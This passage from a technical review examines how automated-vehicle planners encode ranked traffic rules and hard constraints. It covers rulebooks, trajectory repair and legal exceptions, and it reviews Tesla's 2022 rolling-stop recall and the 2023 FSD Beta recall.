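For driving, Penlington and colleagues used an even slower schedule, λ(k) = (k+1)^(1/8), and stopped after 480 steps, when λ is only 2.16. The five rules then have weights of about 1, 0.46, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.05. Reaching λ = 100 would take 10¹⁶ steps. In practice, the planner therefore ends with an ordinary weighted sum that only mildly favors higher-ranked rules. This does little harm when some trajectory satisfies all the important rules, but the ranking is not guaranteed to hold when they conflict.

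In 150 ordinary driving scenarios, Lexicographic Descent tied with the preemptive method in 117, using a tolerance of 0.001 per rule, and violated all five rules less on average. The preemptive method did badly in a few scenarios, leaving the road and stopping in two of them. In 15 versions of a scenario where a car cuts in and brakes for a traffic jam, Lexicographic Descent had the better outcome in 13, usually by changing lane. In the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. Across all 15, however, it violated the top three rules more on average than the preemptive method, which stayed behind the jam.

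Halder and colleagues instead ignore small differences in how badly a rule is violated. Their planner rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels, which can be finer in some ranges than in others, and packs the levels into one number by bit-shifting. For example, with three rules of 16 levels each, the packed number is 256 times the top rule's level, plus 16 times the middle rule's level, plus the bottom rule's level. The worst possible result on the two lower rules adds up to 255, so a single level on the top rule, which adds 256, always outweighs them. The multipliers are still weights, but they follow from the order of the rules and the number of levels. The designer chooses the width of each level. In the paper's main example, the top-ranked trajectory passes a broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane. One that gets about as far without returning ranks lower, and one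 that hits something ranks last.

### Several possible futures

All of these scores assume the planner knows what will happen if the car follows a given trajectory, but at a junction, an oncoming car may yield or keep going. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) points out that planning for the most likely behaviour can be unsafe, while planning for the worst case can limit progress unnecessarily. *Autonomous driving with priority-ordered STL specifications under multimodal uncertainty* (2026), which *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites, addresses the same problem for ranked rules.

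Averaging a rank-preserving reward over the possible futures brings the trade-offs back. Without the small robustness term, a plan that keeps all three rules scores 14.17 in the example above. A plan that keeps them all in 99% of futures and breaks only the collision rule in the other 1% averages 14.09, while a plan that never collides but always drives below the minimum speed scores 12.16. A planner that maximises the average would therefore choose a 1% risk of collision over driving slowly, and the same happens in reinforcement learning.

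A designer could apply the order to the probabilities and always choose the plan with the lowest risk of collision. But then reducing that risk from 0.0010% to 0.0009% outweighs any delay, and the car might never turn left across traffic. To prevent this, someone has to decide which risks are small enough to count as equal.

### ScenicRules and human judgments

ScenicRules, a benchmark, tests whether a ranked set of rules agrees with people's preferences. Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules from earlier work. These allow more than 10³⁵ partial orders, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. For the comparison with people, they ranked safety-critical rules first, then rules for staying on the correct part of the road, enhancing safety, being predictable to other road users, and guarding against future risks. They left out the progress and comfort groups because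 of limitations in the data.

The human judgments came from *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) by Helou and colleagues. Chang and colleagues used the same judgments to compare alternative definitions of the rules.

| Method | Agreement with the aggregate human preference |
|---|---|
| Ranked groups | 80.9% |
| Ranked groups with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Ranked groups with priorities tuned for each scenario | 86.0% |
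| Helou and colleagues' rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

The ranked groups were not trained on these judgments, but they did about as well as the models that were. Most of the differences are within the reported spread of roughly two percentage points.

The 86.0% calls for more caution because some of the gain is probably overfitting. With the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and Chang and colleagues chose the best order for each of the 92 scenarios. They report no separate test data for this step, and choosing the best order on the same judgments used to measure agreement can only raise the agreement.

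In one of the adjusted scenarios, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default order favours a lane change to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance and that a better rule would take responsibility into account, which would mean that changing the priority compensated for a fault in the rule.

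The benchmark also includes 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. Its error value gives each broken rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, then scales the total to between 0 and 1. In near-accidents involving only vehicles, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning both broke at least one rule in more than 96% of runs. The planner's average error value was 0.470 and the policy's was 0.252, so the planner's violations were much more serious. Counting the runs with violations would not have shown this difference. The software searched for difficult situations, so these rates don't describe everyday driving.

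### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues write that national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, rather than engineers. They would leave the other priorities to manufacturers. They put human safety at the top and consider all other priorities between groups of rules open to discussion. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups.

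So far, researchers have mostly set the orders themselves, and the results differ. In the nuTonomy example, the rule against getting stuck ranks above lane keeping, so the car crosses the line to pass an obstacle. Veer and colleagues rank both solid and dashed lines above the minimum speed, so their car stops behind a stationary vehicle if it can, and the order doesn't favor leaving even when the next lane is free. They also rank dashed lines above stop signs, so a car that had to choose would run the stop sign rather than cross a line that drivers may normally cross.

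In another nuTonomy test, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives the car more time to brake and lowers the impact speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle ahead at a higher speed. That order protects the manufacturer from liability, but it is doubtful that the people in the vehicles would choose it.

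There is little evidence on whether people agree about priorities. According to Chang and colleagues, the median annotator in the study by Helou and colleagues agreed with the aggregate preference about 84% of the time. For one pair of trajectories, eight people preferred one and two preferred the other. Chang and colleagues conclude that much of the 20% gap between their rulebook and the human preferences comes from disagreement between people. That conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the 84%, because a rulebook that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100% however divided the annotators were.

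The annotators also judged trajectories rather than the priority of the rules, so two people who both rank pedestrians above lane lines can still disagree about whether a particular gap was too small. A more direct test would use pairs in which one trajectory breaks only the first of two rules and the other breaks only the second, both by clearly visible amounts. If annotators split on those pairs, that would be much better evidence that they disagree about the order of the rules.

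A partial order would let a regulator set only the priorities that have wide support. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can then rank the remaining pairs, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any preference the regulator has fixed. The guarantee doesn't cover rules added higher up. For example, a company that inserts a local traffic rule above passenger comfort can change the car's choice in situations the company has already tested.

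## Enforcing rules as hard constraints

Unlike a rulebook, which always returns a trajectory even when every option breaks a rule, a hard constraint rejects every trajectory that breaks the rule and can leave the car with none.

### Filters, masks and shields

The simplest hard constraint is a filter. A planner generates candidate trajectories and sorts them by cost, a monitor checks them in turn, and the car drives the first one that passes. The monitor only has to output pass or fail, so the filter needs neither robustness scores nor gradients. However, the filter depends entirely on the candidates. *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2021) points out that a monitor that rejects a trajectory doesn't supply an alternative.

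A learned policy can be held to a hard constraint by masking its actions. Suppose the policy assigns 70% probability to changing to the left lane, 20% to staying in lane and 10% to changing to the right lane. If the line on the left is solid, the mask sets the 70% to zero and rescales the other two to 67% and 33%. A shield instead lets the policy choose an action, then replaces it if it is forbidden. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, mention an earlier system that does this by replanning a reinforcement learning agent's action whenever it breaks a traffic rule.

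Masks work well for short lists of actions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a policy with a traffic-rule mask on its lane changes but not on its continuous speed control. The mask can stop such a policy from changing lanes illegally, but not from speeding or tailgating.

The same paper concludes that masking speeds up learning and improves safety in robotics, driving and traffic-signal control, but finds that masks in driving studies tend to be fixed and to ignore the vehicle's current state. A fixed mask can cap the throttle, but a mask that enforces a safe distance has to change with both vehicles' speeds. Training with a mask also gives the policy no incentive to learn the rule, so the mask has to stay in place on the road.

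### Rule-compliant reachable sets

Software can compute all the states the car could reach and delete those that break a rule, instead of testing candidates one at a time. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s and can accelerate at between −8 and 3 m/s². After one second it will be 16 to 21.5 m further on. If it must stay behind a line 18 m ahead, only the positions from 16 to 18 m remain, and the next step starts from those.

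Irani Liu and Althoff do this for the German motorway rules. At each time step, their software:

1. moves the current set forward, treating the car as a point with limits on its speed and acceleration, and removes the positions that other vehicles occupy;
2. splits the result wherever a predicate changes its value, for example at a lane boundary or where "behind" another vehicle becomes "beside" it;
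3. labels each piece with the predicates that are true there;
4. deletes the pieces whose labels break the specification.

The software applies the rule on unnecessary braking in the first step, excluding decelerations above the threshold unless the situation permits abrupt braking. The remaining pieces form a graph, which a motion planner can use to restrict its search.

The sets are deliberately too large, containing every trajectory the car can drive and some that it can't. If a set is empty, no compliant trajectory exists under the model. A non-empty set doesn't guarantee that one exists, so the planner still has to check that the car can drive the trajectory it finds.

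The specification language in this version has "always" but not "once", so it can't directly express that the car has already stopped or that another car cut in recently. Lin and colleagues use a later version that tracks the formula with an automaton.

### Logical constraints in an optimizer

An optimizer can also take the formula as part of its problem. "Keep a safe distance or be out of the lane" becomes two inequalities with a variable z that is either 0 or 1:

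gap ≥ safe distance − M·z

distance outside the lane ≥ −M·(1 − z)

M is a very large number. When z = 0, the car has to keep the safe distance and the second inequality holds automatically. When z = 1, the car has to be out of the lane and the gap no longer matters. Enforcing "always" requires a copy of both inequalities for every snapshot, each with its own z, so a plan with 20 snapshots has 20 of these variables and about a million combinations of their values. Solvers can skip most of the combinations, but the safe distance contains the squares of the speeds, which Lin and colleagues had to approximate with straight segments, and this added further constraints.

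Barrier functions avoid the yes-or-no variables. A barrier function h is at least zero as long as the car is still on course to satisfy the formula, and the controller may only use inputs that satisfy:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now)

If α is 0.2 and the gap is 10 m larger than the safe distance, the surplus must be at least 8 m after the next step and at least 6.4 m after the step after that. It can shrink but never becomes negative. For a deadline, the boundary moves with time. If a vehicle has to reach position 0 within five steps, the condition x + 5 − t ≥ 0 raises the lowest permitted position from −5 at the start to 0 at step five.

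*Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* builds a barrier condition into a planner that samples many random control sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. The planner then pushes the average back towards the region where the barrier condition holds. The most similar earlier planners only add the formula to the cost, so comparing them with the new planner is the closest available test of a constraint against a cost on the same task. In four simulated Mars rover tasks, the new planner achieved a high level of safety, while the other planners of this type in the test did not.

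However, the planner also adds barrier violations to its cost, with a weight that the designer has to set. The experiment therefore compares a combination of constraint and cost with other methods, and none of the tasks involves traffic. A direct test for driving would train one agent with rule penalties and another with a mask, then count violations and completed trips for both.

### A safe-distance violation, filtered and repaired

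Trajectory repair takes a plan from any planner and changes only the part that leads to a rule violation. Suppose the ego vehicle is 40 m behind a car driving at 25 m/s and plans to stay at 30 m/s for four seconds. With the motorway study's parameters, R_G1 requires a gap of 24.2 m. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so in steps of 0.2 s the plan first breaks R_G1 at step 16, after 3.2 s.

A filter would handle this as follows:

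1. The planner sorts its candidates by cost. Constant speed comes first because it is the most comfortable.
2. The monitor rejects it because of the violation at step 16.
3. The next candidate brakes at 0.5 m/s² from the start. It passes at every step, so the car drives it.

The repair method of Lin and colleagues takes a different route:

1. The monitor reports the first violation, at step 16.
2. The software splits the rule into the different ways of keeping it, which are to keep the distance, stay out of the other car's lane, not be behind the other car, or be within the recovery period after a cut-in. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, proposes one of them. It starts with those whose robustness is closest to zero, since they should be easiest to change.
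3. If the proposal is to keep the distance, the software looks for the latest step from which a standard manoeuvre, such as full braking, can still achieve it. Here that is step 15, after 3.0 s.
4. From that step on, it computes the rule-compliant reachable sets and optimizes a smooth trajectory inside them. Braking at 2 m/s² is enough.
5. The monitor checks the repaired trajectory. If the repair fails, the solver proposes another way of keeping the rule.

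| Gap beyond the safe distance | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 15.8 m | 10.8 m | 5.8 m | 0.8 m | −4.2 m |
| Filtered plan | 15.8 m | 12.7 m | 10.0 m | 7.9 m | 6.2 m |
| Repaired plan | 15.8 m | 10.8 m | 5.8 m | 0.8 m | 3.2 m |

Such a late correction works because braking also reduces the safe distance. Braking at 2 m/s² initially reduces it by 6.6 m per second, faster than the gap closes.

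Lin and colleagues argue that local changes make the car more predictable than frequent replanning, but acknowledge that a repaired trajectory may be worse than a completely new plan. Waiting until the last possible step to change the plan also leaves little room for error. If the car ahead drives just 0.2 m/s slower than predicted, the repaired plan breaks the rule at three seconds. In their tests on motorway and stop-line violations, changing the plan as late as possible produced less total jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) than changing it from the start, but it produced more for violations of the priority rule.

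### Success rates and computation times

Lin and colleagues tested repair on 150 scenarios from highD and inD, each up to four seconds long, in which the recorded driver broke a rule. They compared it with an optimizer that uses binary variables and with a filter on sampled trajectories. The times below are for one example of each kind, and the success rates cover all 150 scenarios.

| | Safe distance and speed | Stop line | Priority at a junction |
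|---|---|---|---|
| Time, repair | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Time, optimizer | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
| Time, filter | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Success, repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Success, optimizer | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Success, filter | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

On the motorway, the three methods succeed almost equally often, and repair's main advantage is speed. In the motorway example, the recorded driver breaks the safe-distance rule at step 13 and a speed limit at step 15, and the repaired car brakes from step 12. One of the filter's candidates was lawful and held the initial speed, but the car was accelerating hard at the start, which the cost function penalized, so the filter checked other candidates first. In the priority example, none of the first 270 candidates was lawful, and the filter found a solution only after Lin and colleagues raised the number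 of candidates to 5,508.

The optimizer's low success rate at junctions is weaker evidence against logical constraints in general. The optimizer needs simple convex shapes, so Lin and colleagues enclosed the area where two paths cross in a larger polygon. They attribute the failures to the polygon's size, which suggests that a better approximation would help.

Repair is also approximate. It requires the car to satisfy the rule in the same way throughout the relevant period, whereas the formula lets the car keep its distance at one moment and be out of the lane at the next. Repair can therefore exclude a lawful overtaking manoeuvre. Some of the recorded situations had no lawful solution, so part of the 25% failure rate at junctions comes from cases where finding no solution was correct. The paper doesn't report how large that part is.

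Repair took 114 ms on average and less than 200 ms in over 96% of cases. When Lin and colleagues replaced the reachable sets with a random tree search, the average rose from 120 to 428 ms for the motorway violations, and the search exceeded its one-second limit in all the priority cases. Ordering the proposals by Lin and colleagues' model predictive robustness instead of the older margins saved about 30 ms for the safe-distance rule.

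Repair also tended to take less time as a collision came closer, because there were fewer reachable states to search. The filter took longer, because sampling was less likely to produce a lawful trajectory. *Using Reachable Sets for Trajectory Planning of Automated Vehicles* (2021) similarly reports that computation time typically falls as situations become more complex.

The group also ran the method in CARLA and on a Volkswagen van with a planner that ignored the formalized rules. At a marked stop line, the van stopped for about five seconds instead of the required three, which is lawful, because the sensor software slowed down the computation. These tests show that repair can run on a real vehicle, but they are single demonstrations and don't provide a violation rate.

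### When no trajectory complies

Another driver can make a rule impossible to follow. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and a car cuts in 10 m ahead at 25 m/s. The required gap is 24.2 m, and even full braking can't open that gap instantly. A filter that applied the distance rule without exceptions would reject every candidate, including the one that brakes hardest.

The three-second recovery period in R_G1 solves this case, since steady braking at about 2.2 m/s² restores the safe distance in time. But the recovery period suspends the whole distance rule, so a separate constraint has to prevent a collision in the meantime. If the intruder drives at only 20 m/s, the ego vehicle has to brake at more than 5 m/s² to avoid a collision, even with no reaction delay. Lin and colleagues therefore require collision avoidance throughout the plan.

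A recovery period only helps in situations that the formula's writers anticipated. In other situations, the designer can relax the rule, for example by accepting a smaller gap, or switch to a planner that looks for the smallest violation. The car can also keep ready a fail-safe trajectory that remains safe indefinitely. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues that a safe driving system needs a fallback that can bring the car to a "minimum safe state". On a motorway, that could mean stopping in the lane, which breaks the rule against stopping, so the fallback needs its own exemption.

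Researchers have made these choices so far. Lin and colleagues kept the three-second recovery period from the motorway study. When the solver finds no solution, the repair framework allows either minimum-violation planning or a fail-safe trajectory, and leaves the choice to the designer. Someone who compares the formula with the StVO can find the recovery period, but not what the car does when the solver fails.

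### Violations beyond the horizon

A planner checks the rule only up to the end of its plan. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s on a wet road where it can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so it needs at least 40 m to stop. A stop line is 42 m ahead. A two-second plan at constant speed ends 2 m before the line and passes the check, although the car would cross the line at 2.1 s. When the planner runs again 0.2 s later, the line is 38 m away and the car can no longer stop before it.

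Lin and colleagues follow the common convention that "always" counts everything after the end of the plan as compliant. For the car to stop at a line, the plan must therefore last at least v/(2b) seconds plus the time until the next plan, where v is the speed and b the available braking. Their CARLA tests used three-second plans and replanned once a second. With braking at 5 m/s², a three-second plan is long enough at 15 m/s, where the minimum is 2.5 s, but too short at 30 m/s, where it is 4 s.

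Longer plans take more computation and rely on predictions further into the future. Instead of planning further ahead, the planner can require each plan to end in a state from which the car can still comply, such as moving slowly enough to stop before the next line on the map. The safe-distance rule works this way for rear-end collisions, since it requires enough room to stop no matter what the car ahead does. A learned value function can also estimate what happens after the plan ends, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will be able to comply.

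### What a guarantee covers

If a planner returns only trajectories that pass the monitor, each one satisfies the formula at the moments the monitor checks. Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out that a trajectory can satisfy an "always" rule at every sampled moment and still break it in between. With the 0.2 s time steps of the recorded scenarios, the stop-sign monitor would miss about half the cars that cross the line at 10 m/s without stopping.

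The guarantee also applies to the modelled car, which may move differently from the real one. Irani Liu and Althoff model the car as a point, which leaves out its wheels and any skidding. Lin and colleagues use a more detailed model, but they still needed a feedback controller in CARLA to correct the differences between the planned and actual motion. If a plan leaves 30 cm more than the safe distance and the car strays 50 cm from the plan, the car can break the safe-distance rule even though the plan obeys it.

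The proof for barrier functions assumes that at least one permitted input exists at every step, and a sudden cut-in can violate this assumption. The real-time version in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* also replaces the exact condition with an approximation, so the proof doesn't directly cover the algorithm that runs.

The assumptions about how other road users behave are probably the weakest. Irani Liu and Althoff treat the trajectories stored in each scenario as adequate predictions, and the CARLA tests assume that other vehicles keep their current acceleration. If the car ahead brakes harder than predicted, a plan that passed the monitor's check can break the rule within a second or two.

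A planner can instead consider everything another vehicle could physically do. But this set grows so quickly that it can soon block the whole road, so researchers usually remove illegal behaviour from it. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does this for a road with a no-passing sign. Its method checks whole trajectories against the formula, because deleting the forbidden region from the set at each moment can leave positions that the other car could only have reached by driving through it earlier.

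According to *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, a planner that relies on these smaller sets can guarantee that the car won't be at fault in a collision, but not that it will avoid one. The same limit applies to the claim by Althoff and colleagues that engineers can fully control compliance unless other road users break the rules first. If an oncoming driver ignores the no-passing sign, the ego vehicle may have no safe trajectory left even if it has followed every rule.

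## Deciding when a car may break a rule

A car that follows every formula can still meet a situation where it ought to break one. The law may allow this, as when a driver crosses a stop line on red to let an ambulance through. Breaking a rule may also prevent harm, as when a car crosses a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. Or the designer may want the car to copy a human driving habit, such as rolling through stop signs.

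| Reason for the breach | Most natural encoding | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The law grants an exception | A clause in the formula | The conditions under which the duty lapses |
| The breach avoids harm | A priority between two rules | The order of the rules |
| Drivers commonly do it | A looser threshold | A new number |

Another option is to write a common habit into the formula as an exception. A lawyer can find that exception by reading the formula, whereas changing a number leaves the wording as it was.

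### An ambulance at a red light

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023), wrote legal exceptions as clauses. They speak of an exception when a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, and of a violation when a driver simply breaks it. Their main example is the duty to stop at a red light. With shortened predicate names, it reads:

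G( (at_intersection ∧ red_light) ⇒ (stop_line_in_front ∧ standstill) )

To let an ambulance through, they add an alternative with "or" (∨):

G( (at_intersection ∧ red_light) ⇒ ( (stop_line_in_front ∧ standstill) ∨ (priority_vehicle_behind ∧ past_stop_line) ) )

Anyone can read the new clause and check what it permits against the law. Manas and Paschke cite section 35 of the StVO, but that section exempts the ambulance itself from the traffic rules. The duty of other drivers to clear the way is in section 38.

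The clause permits the car to cross the line but doesn't require it to, so a duty to make way would need a separate rule. A car that stays stopped in front of the line satisfies the formula even with an ambulance behind it. Manas and Paschke built a scenario in which the car does this and the ambulance hits it. They count it as a violation, but the scenario satisfies the formula as printed.

The formula also rejects the normal way of crossing. A car that stands 40 cm before the line and pulls away at 1 m/s² passes the line after 0.9 s. For most of that time it is neither standing still nor past the line, so it breaks the rule. The monitor in the study checked the trajectory only once per second, so it could miss this violation.

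The paper defines an object as "in front" if it is in the same lane and no more than 1.0 m away, and defines "behind" similarly. If the same limit applies to "behind", an ambulance waiting 3 m back doesn't trigger the exception. Once the exception applies, it doesn't limit how far the car may drive into the junction.

Manas and Paschke tested this exception and one other, which requires a car to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing even when the car has a green light. For each, they used one scenario from CommonRoad and one they had altered by hand, and they assumed that the software detects the exceptional situation correctly. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 s on average, so they suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

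In a July 2026 letter to developers, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

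California now lets emergency officials declare an area that driverless cars must leave. This rule comes with a number, so it should be easy to formalize, but two accounts of it differ. According to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), the cars must clear the area within two minutes. El Comercio's *California endurece las reglas para los vehículos autónomos desde julio de 2026* describes a duty of the company to order its fleet out within about two minutes. The corresponding formulas are:

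G( message ⇒ F[0, 120 s] outside_area )

G( message ⇒ F[0, 120 s] ordered_to_leave )

If the company sends the order after 119 seconds and a car then sits in traffic for ten minutes, the car satisfies the formula with "ordered_to_leave" but breaks the one with "outside_area". The difference would matter a great deal to fire crews because the car is still in the area.

### Breaches that avoid harm

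Legislators can't list every emergency, so legal systems usually have a general defence of necessity. In Germany, section 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences justifies a breach if it was the only way to avert a present danger and the protected interest substantially outweighs the one the breach harms.

Ranking the rules captures the "no other way" condition quite well. If the rule protecting pedestrians ranks above the rule against crossing solid lines, the planner crosses a line only when no trajectory satisfies both. Ranking is less suited to the weighing of interests. If avoiding any collision ranks above the line rule, the car would cross the line even to avoid a scratched bumper.

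*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) makes the priority part of a reward. The agent drives in the CARLA simulator, and an object blocks its lane. To get past, it has to cross a solid line, use the oncoming lane and return. Bogdoll and colleagues treat this as an exception that German law grants, though their source is a website about driving licences. Waiting behind the object would harm nobody, so the manoeuvre serves progress more than safety.

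Their rulebook has three rules:

| Rule | LTL formula | Coefficient in normal traffic | Coefficient near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | G(no_collision) | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | G(in_lane) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stay on the road | G(no_out_road) | 1 | 0.1 |

A planned trajectory that breaks a rule receives a penalty of −1 multiplied by the rule's coefficient. For the lane and road rules, the reward function also multiplies the penalty by the distance travelled. During training, software that has access to the obstacle's true position lowers the coefficients as the car approaches the obstacle.

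This is a weighted sum that changes with the situation, so it doesn't guarantee the ranking. Collisions and lane departures each have a further scaling factor. If both were 1, driving 10 m outside the lane near an obstacle would carry the same penalty as a collision. The lower coefficient also applies to leaving the road, even though an exception for crossing a solid line doesn't permit driving on the pavement.

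The agent gets 60 points for reaching the goal in the correct lane, 10 for reaching the right distance in the wrong lane, and loses points for driving slower than 10 km/h or faster than 50 km/h. If passing the obstacle takes 20 m outside the lane and the lane factor is 1, the agent loses 2 points for the breach with the exception and 20 without it. Both penalties are well below 60, so passing is worthwhile even without the exception. The lower penalty presumably helps because an agent that is still exploring loses less when it tries the oncoming lane.

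Bogdoll and colleagues created 1,000 such scenarios, each 80 m long, and used 800 for training. The agent saw each scene from above as a 128 × 128 pixel image. It trained for 40,000 steps, the first 3,000 of them in ordinary traffic. The experiments compared two learning algorithms: DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, and Rainbow, which doesn't.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct control of steering and acceleration | Both algorithms found the scenarios too difficult |
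| Direct control, with the rulebook | No clear effect |
| DreamerV3 choosing whole trajectories | Consistently better |
| DreamerV3 choosing trajectories, with the rulebook | Better still, but short of complete success |

Most of the remaining failures came from returning to the original lane too early. The gain from the rulebook appears only in training curves, and choosing trajectories seems to have mattered more. The two scores measure how far the car got and whether it finished in the right lane. Neither counts unnecessary line crossings, so the results show that the agent learned to use the exception, but they don't show whether it followed the rule elsewhere.

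More recent planners apply the ranking of rules directly. For example, the 2026 planner by Halder and colleagues passes a broken-down vehicle because of how it ranks the rules, without needing someone to switch on a special mode.

### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to copy a common traffic violation. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with NHTSA, dates the function to October 20, 2020, when a software update brought it to the small group of owners testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. FSD Beta steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it.

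The function let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, without stopping. It worked only if seven conditions held:

- The driver had enabled it in the settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The system detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
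- Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Claims Journal (2022) reported that drivers enabled the function by choosing a mode called "Assertive". Posts on social media drew attention to it, and NHTSA began asking questions.

Tesla met the agency on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function and its operating limits. On January 20, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. Another software update, due in early February, would disable the function. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, deaths or warranty claims related to the function.

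Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that there had been no safety issues because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. But Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, states that Tesla has decided that a safety defect exists. Federal rules require that sentence in recall letters, so it is weak evidence of what the company believed.

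NHTSA wrote in its acknowledgement of the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Its reasoning didn't depend on a crash having happened. The agency also told reporters that federal law bans the sale of vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, including "intentional design choices that are unsafe." So the software could be defective even if it worked as Tesla intended.

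The lack of known crashes doesn't show whether rolling stops are safe. Most of the cars had received FSD Beta only in the previous few months, since the number of users grew from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022. If there are no crashes in n rolling stops, the true crash rate is probably below 3/n. So even 100,000 rolling stops without a crash would be compatible with a rate of three crashes per 100,000. A useful comparison would also need the crash rate for full stops under the same seven conditions. Tesla's report doesn't include the number of rolling stops.

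### The same manoeuvre under two thresholds

Under the Munich group's standstill tolerance of 0.1 m/s, a car rolling through at just under 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) counts as moving, so it breaks the stop rule. If someone raises the tolerance to 2.5 m/s, the same car counts as standing still, even though the formula and the concretized sentence that a lawyer approved haven't changed.

R-IN1 also requires the car to stand still for three seconds within 1.0 m of the line, and a rolling car doesn't spend that long in the last metre:

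| Speed | Standstill at a tolerance of 0.1 m/s | Standstill at 2.5 m/s | Time in the last metre | Keeps R-IN1 at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mph, the slowest in Tesla's report | Yes | Yes | 22 s | Yes |
| 2 mph, Musk's figure | No | Yes | 1.1 s | No |
| 5.5 mph | No | Yes | 0.4 s | No |

To accept the rolling stop at 5.5 mph, the engineer also has to cut the required time to 0.4 s or extend the distance to about 7.5 m. Both are user-defined parameters too, so the rule's wording doesn't change. The simpler LTL version sets no duration, so changing the tolerance alone is enough.

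The tolerance affects the reward just as much. At 2 mph (0.9 m/s), the margin for standing still is −0.8 m/s under the strict tolerance and +1.6 m/s under the loose one. An agent that learns from this margin would lose points for a rolling stop under the strict tolerance but earn points under the loose one.

A looser threshold also reproduces Tesla's function poorly, because it drops the other conditions. It allows a rolling stop in front of a waiting pedestrian or on a fast road with poor visibility, and only the separate rule on giving way might still forbid it. If other rules use the same predicate, their meaning changes too. For example, a car moving through a motorway jam at 2 m/s would count as stopped.

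A faithful version would list the seven conditions in an exception clause. Anyone who compared the formula with the traffic code would then see that the code has no such exception. A designer who wants to allow rolling stops openly should therefore prefer the clause, and an auditor should check the thresholds first.

### From the 2023 recall to the robotaxis

A year later, Tesla recalled every vehicle with FSD Beta, 362,758 in total. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) says that the software could potentially infringe "local traffic laws or customs" in four situations:

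- driving through certain junctions when the light had been yellow for some time;
- the "perceived duration" of a stop at some stop signs, especially at empty junctions;
- adjusting speed where the limit changes;
- driving straight on from certain turn-only lanes.

In a passage quoted by InsideEVs, NHTSA instead described the stop-sign problem as entering the junction without a complete stop. In terms of the formula, Tesla placed the fault in the required duration of the standstill, while NHTSA placed it in the standstill itself. If NHTSA was right, some cars were still rolling through stop signs after the first recall. The agency concluded that travelling through junctions in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner" increases the risk of a crash.

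NHTSA had asked for this recall on January 25, 2023. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but on February 7 it agreed to the recall and promised a software update. The company had found 18 warranty claims that might be related but knew of no injuries or deaths. Fortune (2023) called the recall the most serious action against Tesla up to then.

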